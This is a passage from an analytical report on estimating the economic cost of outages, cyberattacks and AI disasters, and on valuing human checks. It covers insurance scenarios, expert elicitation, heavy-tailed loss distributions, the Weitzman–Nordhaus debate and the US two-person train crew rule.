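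Making up work becomes harder as an outage goes on. Staff can clear one day's backlog in the following week, but a month's backlog might take most of a year, and customers will have gone elsewhere by then. Stocks run out, paper records pile up and people working by hand get tired. A long outage can cost more per hour than a short one for these reasons. It can also cost less per hour if the worst damage happens at the start, as when a furnace cools or a batch of medicine spoils. Analysts often lack the data to tell which applies. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's model estimates the cost of American power cuts from customers' incomes, industries and electricity use, but the laboratory was still planning to add the effect of an outage's length.

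The opening example assumed a steady cost of $10m an hour. If the first 24 hours instead cost $5m an hour and the next 24 cost $15m an hour, or the other way round, the total without recovery capacity is still $480m, but the value of the retained staff changes.

| Assumption about the loss | Loss without staff | Loss with staff | Value of staff per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady $10m an hour | $480m | $144m | $67m |
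| $5m an hour on the first day, $15m on the second | $480m | $72m | $82m |
| $15m an hour on the first day, $5m on the second | $480m | $216m | $53m |
| Steady, but firms later make up half the loss from a one-day outage and a quarter from a two-day outage | $360m | $72m | $58m |

In the last row, making up work later halves the loss with staff but cuts the loss without them by only a quarter. The yearly value falls by 14%, much less than the totals. Applying the same discount to every outage, long or short, would understate the value of a quick recovery.

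The frequency of outages affects the estimate more than any of these adjustments. If the sector's systems fail once every ten years instead of once every five, the $67m falls to $34m. Twenty years without a failure would not rule out the lower rate with much confidence, since the chance of such a record would be about 14%, compared with about 2% at the higher rate.

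## Disaster scenarios and expert judgement

Analysts estimate the cost of a disaster that has never happened by inventing a scenario and working out what the losses would be. They have no record to work from, as they do after an outage, when they can find out how long it lasted and roughly how many people it stopped from working. Published figures for cyberattacks and AI disasters reach trillions of dollars, but they usually assume the disaster happens. The expected loss also depends on how likely the disaster is, which is much harder to estimate.

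### How to build a scenario

The analyst first chooses an event, such as the failure of a widely used AI model, and then traces which firms depend on it and how long they would be without it. An extended version of the outage formula converts the disruption into money:

*lost output = output per day × days × share from firms that use the model × share of their work that stops × share never made up*

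Suppose a country produces $10bn a day, the model fails for three days, and firms that use it account for 20% of output. If a quarter of their work stops and they later make up only half of it, the country loses $750m of output. A fuller scenario would add the losses of those firms' customers and suppliers.

The estimate is the product of its inputs, so their errors also multiply. If each of the last three inputs could be half or twice its assumed value, the loss could be between $94m and $6bn. It would reach those extremes only if all three errors went in the same direction, so the estimate may still be right to within an order of magnitude.

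The last step is to multiply the $750m cost of one failure by its annual probability, if the analyst can defend one. At one failure every 50 years, the expected loss is $15m a year. Without a probability, the analyst can't estimate the expected loss.

### A cyberattack on payment systems

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on a scenario in which a cyberattack disrupts a major payment system (Lloyd's, 2023). The scenario involves simultaneous, highly sophisticated attacks on several financial organisations (CIR Magazine, *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack*). The series it belongs to covers 107 countries and 277 cities (Lloyd's, *Building global resilience against systemic risk*). The model estimates the loss in gross domestic product (GDP) over five years at three levels of severity.

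| Severity | Loss over five years | Stated probability | Stated frequency | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2tn | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years | $73bn |
| Severe | About $9tn | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years | About $46bn |
| Extreme | $16tn | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years | $19bn |
| Any of the three | $3.5tn on average | 3.94% | | About $140bn |

(The $9tn is what the severe case must cost for the other figures to agree.)

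Lloyd's headline was that a major cyberattack exposes the global economy to a loss of $3.5tn. That is the probability-weighted average across the three severities, assuming one of the attacks happens. Including the 96% chance that none does reduces the expected loss to $140bn.

It is unclear whether the $140bn is the expected loss for one year or for five. Lloyd's describes the percentages as probabilities over the next five years, but they match the stated frequencies only if they are annual. An event that happens once in 30 years on average has a 3.3% chance in any one year and about a 16% chance over five. If the percentages are annual, the expected loss is $140bn a year. If they cover five years, it is $28bn a year, and a major attack would happen about once in 150 years. Electronic payment networks are only a few decades old, so their history is too short to confirm either set of probabilities.

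The external share of such a loss would be high. Insurers worldwide collected just over $9bn in cyber premiums in the year before the scenario appeared, so they could pay only a small part of the $3.5tn. Most of the rest would fall on people and businesses with no say in how the payment system was protected. Lloyd's has some financial interest in a large estimate, since its market handles over a fifth of the world's cyber premiums.

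Lloyd's does not appear to have modelled an AI failure in this way. The other scenarios it names in the series are extreme weather leading to food and water shortages, geopolitical conflict, economic stagnation and a human pandemic, which Lloyd's estimates would cost $13.6tn. In July 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* still recommended that the market's governing council commission or prompt AI catastrophe scenarios.

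### A $100bn AI disaster

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes a rough AI disaster scenario. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published the report with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI developers, who may not all endorse every claim. In the worst case, the disaster does about $100bn of direct damage and then reduces American GDP by several trillion dollars over five years. Most of the loss comes from the reaction, as insurers withdraw cover, firms stop adopting AI and investors pull out.

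The $100bn figure is an assumption. The report does not derive it from a particular failure or number of victims, and assigns it no probability. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, calls it a risk scenario, not a forecast. The size is not far-fetched, since it is about seven times Parametrix's estimate of worldwide losses from the CrowdStrike outage.

The estimates in the trillions have a weaker basis. The report supports them with cyber catastrophe scenarios and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2026 prices, it values the loss of life in those attacks at $14bn and the loss of property at $42bn. Including lost output brings the total to about $150bn, or about 2.7 times the direct damage. At the same ratio, a disaster causing $100bn of direct damage would have a total loss of $270bn, whereas a total of $3tn would require a ratio of 30.

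The ratio may well be higher for AI, because government intervention limited the economic damage after the 2001 attacks and the American economy now depends heavily on investment in AI. A loss of $3tn over five years would be about 2% of American output, which is plausible for a recession. But according to the report, disappointing returns could end the AI boom without any disaster. If the boom would have ended anyway, the disaster would only have brought part of the loss forward, so the analyst should not count all of it.

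Unlike the $100bn disaster, another figure in the report comes with a calculation whose inputs a critic can change. The company estimates that the American economy could miss out on about $200bn if insurers do not support the adoption of AI. It starts from an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI will raise American GDP by up to 5.4% in ten years, or about $1.97tn. It then assumes that this gain is proportional to the country's score for AI readiness, currently 0.77, and compares a score of 0.71 with one of 0.79. The difference is $205bn. Someone who thinks 0.71 is too pessimistic can try 0.74 and get about $128bn.

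The company sells AI insurance, so it gains if businesses and insurers take the risk seriously. Fortune (2025) reports that its co-founder Rune Kvist predicted a $500bn market for such insurance. PYMNTS quotes another co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, as saying that businesses cannot adopt AI unless they know somebody has quantified and managed the risk. This interest is a good reason to ask how the company arrived at its figures, but it doesn't make them wrong.

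### Catalogues of possible losses

Other insurance bodies have listed what could go wrong without estimating the cost. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, groups dozens of possible AI losses by type of policy. In one, an AI system that inspects power lines for a utility overlooks vegetation or damaged parts, and the resulting fires interrupt the electricity supply. In another, errors in automated trading bring down a company's share price and its investors sue.

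The list helps identify ways a missing check could cause harm. In at least eleven of the scenarios, an AI system has taken over the checking and fails to notice something that a person might otherwise have looked for, such as a tumour on a scan, a crack in a bridge, a suspicious payment or illegal cargo in a container. Most of the harm in the power-line example would fall on people who never chose the system.

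The list mostly omits single failures that cause many losses at once. The association keeps a systemic failure of automated vehicles, but it has removed a power cut caused by an AI malfunction and two entries in which many casualty or property losses accumulate together. A total of the remaining scenarios would therefore cover mostly separate accidents.

CyberCube, the cyber-risk modelling company, gives more attention to common failures. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort AI losses into six families:

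- legal exposure from the design of a model, such as copyright claims;
- wrong or harmful output that a person then acts on;
- wrong decisions that the AI system carries out itself;
- physical damage and injury;
- attacks that use or exploit AI;
- failures in the supply chain, such as a flawed or withdrawn model.

Wrong output becomes a wrong decision when no person chooses whether to act on it, so a firm that removes this human check moves its errors from the first family to the second. CyberCube's framework does not estimate the losses in both families for the same system. If it did, the difference would be close to the cost of the missing check.

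Supply-chain failures can affect every user of a model at once, even if the model works properly. CyberCube's example is Anthropic's Fable 5, which was available for three days in June 2026 before the US government forced its withdrawal. Customers got it back on 1 July. Staff who could still do the work without it would have protected a firm that depended on the model, but reviewing the model's answers would not have.

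Such dependence is widespread. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing infrastructure. These shares overstate how much work would stop if one of the companies failed, because most developers of AI applications keep a backup with a different model provider. Outsiders can only guess how much would stop, because they lack the data for a better estimate. Laux and colleagues point out that a scan of a company's network can reveal that it uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but not easily what for.

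### Asking insurers to price an invented disaster

A US government programme already collects loss estimates for events that have never happened. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain that after the 2001 attacks, the government agreed to share very large terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2016, the Treasury has run an annual exercise in which it describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions specify the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so that each insurer can work out which of its policies would pay.

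The 2026 exercise combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys several data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The total loss in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240bn. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and more than 700 may have taken part that year. The programme costs the government $4m to $7m a year.

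Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. They acknowledge that an AI disaster might be global and set off others, so a scenario confined to one place could miss most of the loss. But they argue that many of the estimates would carry over. A biological weapon, for example, does much the same damage whether or not AI helped to design it. They also note that many people thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001, yet a market for terrorism insurance now exists.

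The reply is convincing about the size of the loss but not about its probability, because a damage estimate for a biological attack does not show how much AI raises the chance of one. The exercise also estimates what insurers and the government would have to pay, so it leaves out uninsured losses. Parametrix expected insurance to cover at most a fifth of the Fortune 500's losses from the CrowdStrike outage. If the same were true of an AI disaster, an estimate based on insurance policies would miss most of the harm.

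### Estimating the probability

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the distribution of possible losses from AI catastrophes, rather than predict a particular disaster. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate both how likely each is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine these estimates into summary figures, and the process starts again with new scenarios.

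The paper starts from a standard insurance model in which catastrophes happen at random and each causes a loss of random size. If the number of catastrophes is independent of their size, the expected loss is again the yearly frequency times the average loss. Estimating either one requires some idea of what could happen. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. An estimate based only on past losses covers only the first group. Each round of scenario writing lets the underwriters include a few more catastrophes, though some will always remain unimagined.

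*Dark Speculation* recommends that the writers and the underwriters work independently. This is sensible because people tend to find a vivid story more believable, even though each added detail makes the story less likely. A caesium bomb on one particular corner in Atlanta has almost no chance of happening, so a useful probability must cover a whole class of similar attacks, and someone has to decide how wide that class is.

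Expert elicitation means asking specialists for numbers in a structured way and combining their answers. The rule for combining the answers can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose three underwriters put the yearly probability of a $100bn disaster at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The average is 0.37%, which gives an expected loss of $370m a year. The median is 0.1%, which gives $100m. The highest estimate accounts for almost all of the average, but raising it to 1 in 10 would leave the median unchanged.

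Experts have sometimes done well with little data. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers were rating the risk of nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, probably in part because engineers inspected the plants. But the paper estimates that a full cycle of development, use and learning takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with about 50 years for nuclear plants, so an inspector's knowledge of an AI system goes out of date much sooner.

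The report also gives a reason to doubt insurers' current judgement of AI. Nearly half of the underwriters in a Lloyd's Market Association survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses described their governance of autonomous agents as mature. The surveys asked different questions of different groups, and insurers may have chosen to cover more careful firms. Even so, the gap suggests some underwriters are too optimistic.

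Experience will only slowly correct errors in the estimated probability of a disaster, because ten years without one is likely whether the yearly probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

### The part due to a missing check

Even with a reliable probability, a disaster scenario gives the cost of the disaster, not the cost of a missing human check. For some disasters, AI only makes an existing danger more likely. If AI raised the yearly probability of a pandemic like the one in Lloyd's scenario by 1 in 10,000, it would add about $1.4bn a year to the expected loss. If a person reviewing suspicious requests to the AI system would have prevented half of that added risk, the missing review accounts for about $0.7bn a year, while the pandemic itself would cost nearly 20,000 times as much.

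Analysts could isolate the effect of a check by running the same scenario with and without it. In the earlier example, a three-day failure of an AI model cost $750m. Suppose that estimate assumes the firms have kept staff who can do the work. Without such staff, the disruption might last six days and stop half of the firms' work instead of a quarter, at a cost of $3bn. Keeping the staff would therefore save $2.25bn per failure. With one failure every 50 years, that averages $45m a year. If 70% of the loss falls on outsiders, the expected external cost of not keeping the staff is $31.5m a year.

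Lloyd's three severities describe increasingly bad outcomes, but they do not show how the same attack would unfold with weaker oversight. *Dark Speculation* comes closer by recommending scenarios that describe in detail the causes and what could have reduced the damage. An underwriter could use these details to make an explicit judgement about what a person with the power to intervene would have changed.

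### Guesses and omissions

Defenders of these estimates often argue that a stated guess can be criticised and revised, while leaving a risk out amounts to valuing it at zero. Suppose past losses average $100m a year, and underwriters add a $50bn disaster with a yearly probability of 1 in 200 and a $400bn disaster with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. These add expected losses of $250m and $400m a year, which raises the estimate to $750m. If the underwriters are right, an analyst who used only past losses would miss 87% of the total.

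But a bad guess can be further from the truth than zero. If the underwriters overstated both probabilities tenfold, the correct total is $165m. The estimate from past losses is then $65m too low, while the one that includes the scenarios is $585m too high. The defence therefore depends on people revising the guesses, which they can do only if the probabilities and losses are published with the total. Someone who doubts the 1 in 200 probability could then replace it with 1 in 2,000, which lowers the total to $525m, and see whether the check is still worth its cost.

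## Why rare, very large losses decide the total

Two imagined disasters contributed $650m of the $750m expected loss in the last example, although the chance of either in a given year was only about 0.6%. Real losses can be just as concentrated in rare events if their distribution has a heavy tail.

### The power law

The standard model of a heavy tail is the power law, or Pareto distribution:

*probability that a loss exceeds x = (smallest loss ÷ x)^α*

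Here α is the tail exponent. If α is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. If α is 2, they are a hundred times as rare, and if it is 0.5, only about three times as rare. Under a power law with α equal to 1, the largest of a thousand losses is typically around 700 times the median. By comparison, heights roughly follow a bell curve, and the tallest of a thousand men is only about an eighth taller than average.

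The exponent also determines whether the average is finite. Suppose the smallest loss is $1m and α is 1. Losses between $1m and $10m make up 90% of all losses and contribute $2.3m to the average. Losses between $10m and $100m make up only 9%, but they also contribute $2.3m, as does every further tenfold band, so without an upper limit the average is infinite. It is also infinite if α is below 1, because each band then contributes more than the one before, but if α is above 1 the contributions shrink from band to band and the average is finite.

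### An example with fifty losses

No real loss is unlimited, so suppose that any loss above $1tn counts as exactly $1tn. If R is the cap divided by the smallest loss, then

*average = smallest loss × (1 + (R^(1 − α) − 1) ÷ (1 − α))*

When α is exactly 1, the average is the smallest loss × (1 + ln R).

An analyst with a record of 50 losses can estimate α by dividing each loss by $1m, taking the natural logarithm of each result, and dividing 50 by the sum of the logarithms. The standard error is about α ÷ √50. If the estimate is 1.0, the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 1.28.

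Across that interval, the median loss falls from about $2.6m to $1.7m, but the average falls from about $168m to $4.5m, and is $14.8m at an exponent of 1.0. Fifty losses are therefore enough to estimate a typical loss fairly well, but they leave the average uncertain by a factor of 37. With 200 losses, the interval narrows to between 0.86 and 1.14, but the average could still be anywhere from $7m to $43m.

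Even these ranges are optimistic, because they depend on the power law holding exactly up to $1tn. The largest of 50 losses would typically be about $73m, so the analyst has no evidence about losses thousands of times larger. The ranges also depend on the losses being independent. If ten of them came from one faulty model update, the record would contain less information than 50 independent losses would.

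### Why a short record usually understates the average

With an exponent of 1, only one loss in 1,000 exceeds $1bn, but these losses account for 53% of the $14.8m average. A record of 50 losses has a 95% chance of containing no loss that large. In half of all such records, no loss exceeds $73m, and the average loss in those records is about $4.3m, less than a third of the true average.

A record that does contain a $1bn loss has an average that is too high, since that loss alone adds $20m to the average of all 50. The overestimates and underestimates cancel out over all possible records. But an analyst has only one record, and its average is much more likely to be too low than too high.

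The same problem can make a worthwhile check look wasteful. Suppose a firm would suffer one such loss a year without a check, and preventing it with a check costs $8m a year. The check saves society an average of $6.8m a year after its cost. But a manager who looked at a typical 50 years of losses at similar firms without the check would conclude that it would cost more than it saved.

### What a human check does to the tail

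The value of a check depends on the size of the losses it prevents as well as their number. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors that would cost less than $100m but none of the larger ones, perhaps because the largest errors come from a shared model and look plausible to everybody. With an exponent of 1, the reviewers prevent 79% of losses by number but only 25% of the total harm.

Now suppose reviewers are better at noticing large errors, as the experts who reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos were. They miss every error that costs $1m, 52% of those that cost $10m, 28% of those that cost $100m, and so on in the same proportion. These reviewers prevent only 22% of losses but 76% of the harm. A catch rate that counts all errors equally would rank them below the other group of reviewers, even though they prevent more of the harm.

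A check can also change the exponent itself. Suppose the harm from a failure starts at $1m and grows by about 10% an hour until somebody stops it, and that the chance of somebody stopping it is the same in every hour. The final losses then follow a power law, with

*α = rate of stopping ÷ rate of growth*

If people take 7.8 hours on average to stop a failure, the exponent is 1.28. If the firm dismisses its reviewers and the average time rises to 13.9 hours, the exponent falls to 0.72. The delay less than doubles, but with losses capped at $1tn, the average loss rises from $4.5m to $168m.

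This result depends on harm compounding, as it does when an intruder uses each compromised system to reach others. If harm builds up at a steady rate, as Knight Capital's losses may roughly have done, doubling the average delay only doubles the average loss during the delay. An analyst therefore needs to know how harm grows before anyone intervenes, which incident databases seldom record.

### Measured tails

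Banks keep records of operational losses, which come from fraud, mistakes and failed systems rather than from bad loans. Of the well-documented kinds of loss, these are probably the most similar to losses from unchecked automated decisions. Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy analysed about 47,000 operational losses that 89 banks reported in an international exercise in 2002. In six of the eight lines of business, his estimates imply an exponent below 1, which means the average loss is infinite. The lowest was about 0.72, in commercial banking. If even one line of business has an infinite average loss, so does the whole bank.

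*Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) discusses how infinite-mean losses affect diversification for banks that model the frequency and size of their losses separately (the loss distribution approach, or LDA). Combining two independent risks usually less than doubles the extreme quantiles of the loss. If the tail exponent is below 1, the extreme quantiles more than double, and at 0.72 they grow about 2.6 times as large. Pooling losses among firms then gives much less protection than it did for the simulated AI agents, at least until losses approach whatever cap applies.

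Other researchers dispute the exponents. In *Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, Embrechts contrasts Moscadelli's results with those of Dutta and Perry (2006), who rejected his statistical method and proposed a different family of curves. One of their criteria was that a curve should give a realistic figure for the capital a bank needs. This is understandable, because a bank has to be able to use the figure, but an implausibly large figure is not evidence that large losses are rare.

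Losses from nuclear accidents are even more uneven. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) catalogued 174 accidents since 1946 and found that the 2011 Fukushima disaster caused nearly 60% of the total damage.

*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) converts the 60% share into an exponent of 0.4. In a pure power law with an exponent α below 1, the total is on average 1 ÷ (1 − α) times the largest event. For an exponent of 0.4, that is 1.67 times, which gives the largest event a 60% share. This exponent is a rough inference from one ratio rather than a fit to all 174 accidents, and a higher exponent could easily produce the same share by chance.

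The paper also argues that the worst nuclear accidents are "dragon kings", events too large to fit the power law that describes the others. Its proposed explanation is that a release of radiation above some threshold can run out of control. The evidence is inconclusive, partly because the shape of the distribution among the 20 largest accidents weakens the statistical tests. If the paper is right, a power law with the correct exponent for ordinary accidents would still underestimate the worst ones.

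Studies of cyber losses disagree about whether the average is finite, partly because they measure different things. *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) studied breaches from 2000 to 2015 and estimated that the exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. It measured the number of items stolen, which need not be proportional to cost. If a breach a hundred times as large costs only ten times as much, the exponent for cost is twice as high, 0.74 instead of 0.37.

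In *Building up cyber resilience by better grasping cyber risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2023) analysed cybercrime complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a national police force. They found a heavy tail but concluded that the average loss is finite, which implies a tail exponent above 1. However, police complaints probably include few losses from failures that hit thousands of large companies at once, and those losses would matter most for the tail.

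### Whether AI losses follow the same pattern

A few very large losses could well make up most of the total for AI too. Many firms depend on the same few models, an automated system can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone notices, and attackers can use one compromised system to reach the next. But limits on what systems can do may make very large losses less likely. For example, a payment system can reject any transfer above a fixed amount, and a firm can limit how many records an agent may change in an hour.

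Nobody has yet shown which pattern holds, because nobody has a suitable record of losses. Carpenter and colleagues call the lack of historical data the core challenge in insuring AI risks. Insurers need past events that resemble both one another and what may happen next. Neither the incident databases nor the early insurance claims provide such events.

If the true exponent were 0.8, about 60 independent losses above a common threshold would usually be enough to place the 95% interval for the exponent below 1. If it were 0.9, an analyst would need more than 300. The systems would also have to stay similar while the losses accumulated. Wheatley and colleagues found that the distribution of nuclear damage changed shortly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and that the rate per reactor of accidents causing over $20m of damage has fallen since the 1970s. AI systems change much faster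 than reactors, so old losses may reflect systems that nobody uses any more.

### Weitzman's argument and Nordhaus's reply

The expected loss in dollars can be infinite under measured exponents, but only if losses have no cap. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that expected harm can be unbounded even though nobody can lose more than everything they have. He called this argument the dismal theorem.

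Weitzman's argument starts from uncertainty about the spread of possible outcomes. Suppose future economic growth follows a bell curve whose spread nobody knows. An economist must estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, so should give some weight to the possibility that it is much larger than it appears. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a distribution with a power-law tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

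An extra dollar is worth more to people who have lost nearly everything. In a standard economic model, it might be worth 100 times as much if consumption falls to a tenth, 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth, and a million times as much if it falls to a thousandth. Suppose the probabilities of these falls are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Multiplying each probability by the value of an extra dollar gives 0.1, 1 and 10. Each worse outcome adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total has no limit if this pattern continues. If the probability instead fell by a factor of 1,000 at each step, the terms would be 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the total would be modest.

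In Weitzman's model, the probability of larger losses falls too slowly for the expected total to converge, so society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to have slightly more in the worst futures. A dollar cap on losses doesn't prevent this, because the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing.

William Nordhaus, also a climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He considered the second condition unrealistic because it implies that society would pay almost any amount to remove a minute chance of extinction, and people do not pay that much to prevent asteroid impacts. A heavy tail in temperature also does not guarantee a heavy tail in consumption, because people can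 respond as evidence accumulates.

Nordhaus's reply makes the total finite, but the total still depends on how bad someone decides the worst outcome can be. In the example above, stopping after three steps gives a total of 11.1, and stopping after five gives 1,111. Weitzman later said that the infinity should not be taken literally and defended the narrower claim that assumptions about extreme outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. Nordhaus accepted that extreme outcomes sometimes matter this much but denied that they always do.

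Expected harm also can't be used to choose between two options if it is infinite for both. Removing human checks from an AI system might raise the chance of a catastrophe, but keeping them might slow the system down and delay a vaccine that would prevent another. If both expected harms were infinite, even someone who fully accepted Weitzman's result would need another way to decide.

### Harm that money cannot repair

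Some harms are hard to include in an average because no later payment can make up for them. The Robodebt settlements could compensate bereaved relatives but not the people who had died. Government analysts put a value on preventing deaths, based on what people pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $125 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, preventing one death is valued at $12.5m. That figure is useful for comparing safety measures, but it is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. It was also not meant for disasters that kill enough people to stop the survivors' institutions from working.

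The case for waiting before dropping human reviewers is stronger when the harm would be irreparable. Suppose a firm can save $2m a year by dropping its reviewers. There is a 10% chance that its AI system has a flaw that would do $100m of harm during the coming year without them, and a year of testing would reveal the flaw. If the harm is permanent, dropping the reviewers now costs society an expected $10m to save $2m. If the firm could undo the harm for $15m, the expected cost would be only $1.5m, and dropping them now would be worthwhile.

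### Deciding without a reliable average

One way to decide is to cap the loss, repeat the calculation with several caps and publish all the results. The table shows these results for the example in which the smallest loss is $1m. It also gives the tail quantiles, which an analyst can report instead of the average.

| Measure of a single loss | Exponent 0.72 | Exponent 1.0 | Exponent 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
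| Median | $2.6m | $2.0m | $1.7m |
| Average with a $1bn cap | $22m | $7.9m | $4.1m |
| Average with a $1tn cap | $168m | $14.8m | $4.5m |
| Average with a $100tn cap | $618m | $19.4m | $4.6m |
| Exceeded 1 time in 100 | $600m | $100m | $37m |
| Exceeded 1 time in 1,000 | $14.7bn | $1.0bn | $221m |
| Average of the worst 1%, with a $1tn cap | $15.6bn | $1.0bn | $160m |

The cap matters a great deal when the exponent is 0.72 but hardly at all when it is 1.28. We don't need to settle which cap is right if a check is worth its cost at every plausible one.

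The cap also differs between the firm and society. Suppose a firm is liable for all the harm it causes but has only $50m to pay with. It can then lose at most $50m, while society can lose up to $1tn. The external share of the average loss is 25% if the exponent is 1.28, 67% if it is 1.0 and 95% if it is 0.72. Uncertainty about the tail therefore makes the external share as hard to determine as the average loss.

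Tail quantiles do not depend on the cap, as long as they are below it. An organisation can use them to decide how much money or how many staff it needs to survive a 1-in-100 loss. Expected shortfall also reflects the size of the losses beyond the quantile, but it is even less certain than the average. Between the lowest and highest exponents in the table, the average with a $1tn cap varies by a factor of 37 and the expected shortfall by a factor of nearly 100. Without a cap, both are infinite when the exponent is 1 or below.

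Break-even analysis, applied earlier to Knight Capital's double-checks, avoids the average altogether. In general form, the threshold is

*break-even probability = (cost of check − ordinary harm prevented) ÷ (disaster loss × chance that the check stops it)*

The hypothetical firm's reviewers cost $2m a year but, at a 20% catch rate, prevent only $1m of ordinary harm. If they would also have a 20% chance of stopping a $10bn disaster, keeping them is worthwhile for society when the disaster's yearly probability is above 1 in 2,000 ($1m ÷ $2bn).

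This threshold is easier to discuss than an exact probability. The three underwriters in the earlier example put the probability of a disaster at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but if they gave the same estimates for this disaster, two of them would keep the reviewers.

The firm's own threshold is far higher. It bears only 30% of the ordinary harm, so the reviewers save it $0.3m but cost $2m. If it has $50m to lose in the disaster, a one-in-five chance of stopping the disaster is worth $10m. The firm would keep the reviewers only if the disaster had a yearly probability above 17%, 340 times society's threshold.

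The answer depends on the assumed size of the disaster and on what the check could do about it. It can also mislead when many checks protect against the same disaster. If 1,000 such firms must all keep their reviewers to have a one-in-five chance of stopping it, the net cost is $1bn a year instead of $1m, and the yearly chance of the disaster would have to be above one in two to justify that cost. People also have little experience of very small probabilities, so someone sure that a risk is above 1 in 2,000 may not be able to explain why it isn't 1 in 20,000.

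### The two-person train crew

An American rule on train crews shows what a government can and can't quantify when it decides to keep a human check. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and some railways now run trains with one. In July 2013, a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Canada, killing 47 people. American regulators proposed a two-person rule in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019 because their accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. A court overturned the withdrawal in 2021.

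The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, which took effect in June 2024, normally requires trains to carry at least two crew members, an engineer who drives and usually a conductor. Most exceptions are for smaller railways and some passenger and tourist trains. Large railways that want to run trains with one person, and most others that want to start carrying hazardous materials that way, must show that it would be at least as safe as using two.

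The agency put the cost of the rule at $6.6m over ten years, or about $0.9m a year, at a 7% discount rate. Two-thirds of the cost is for alerters, devices that stop a train automatically when the engineer stops responding. The rest covers operating rules, notices, risk assessments, annual reports and government administration.

The agency did not put a dollar value on the benefits, because it lacked the data. It argued that a second person can set hand brakes, respond to a breakdown or take over if the engineer falls ill. It acknowledged that one kind of accident it hoped to prevent, in which a lone engineer collapses on a train without an alerter, had not yet happened. The cost estimate also omits the wages of second crew members and what railways might spend to make one-person trains safe enough for approval.

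A rough break-even calculation shows how much these omissions matter. At $12.5m per death, the 47 deaths at Lac-Mégantic amount to a loss of about $590m, not counting property damage or the evacuation of 2,000 people. If the rule costs $0.9m a year and would certainly prevent such an accident, it pays for itself if the accident would otherwise happen more than once in about 620 years. If the rule has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the accident, the threshold is once in 62 years.

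Suppose the rule also makes railways keep 1,000 crew members they would otherwise have cut, at $100,000 each per year. The cost rises to about $101m a year. Even if the rule were certain to prevent the accident, it would have to avert one about every six years to pay for itself on this basis alone. The true number of jobs is hard to establish, because most trains already had two crew members in 2024 and nobody knows how many railways would have switched. Both the cost and the benefit of a check therefore depend on what would have happened without it.

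The agency also pointed to a 41% rise in the rate of accidents caused by human factors between 2013 and 2022, from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles. That is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence for this check because most trains already had two-person crews. Canadian investigators did not establish that a second crew member would have prevented the Lac-Mégantic accident. The rule requires annual reports from specially approved one-person operations, and these may eventually provide better evidence.

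Six railways and two trade groups challenged the rule in court, arguing among other things that the agency had ignored substantial labour costs. In August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit rejected all their arguments in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* and left the rule in force. The court held that an agency may regulate without robust quantitative data if it explains its decision reasonably. The ruling concerns the agency's legal powers, not whether the rule's benefits exceed its costs.

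Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* reports that one of the three judges dissented, partly over the law on agencies that change their position. In September, Curley (2026) reported in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* that industry groups had asked the full court to rehear the case. The court does not appear to have ruled on that request. Any new rule of this kind would face a stricter procedure, because since May 2026 the US transport department has had to include a cost-benefit analysis with each new rule or explain why none is warranted (National Law Review, *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*).
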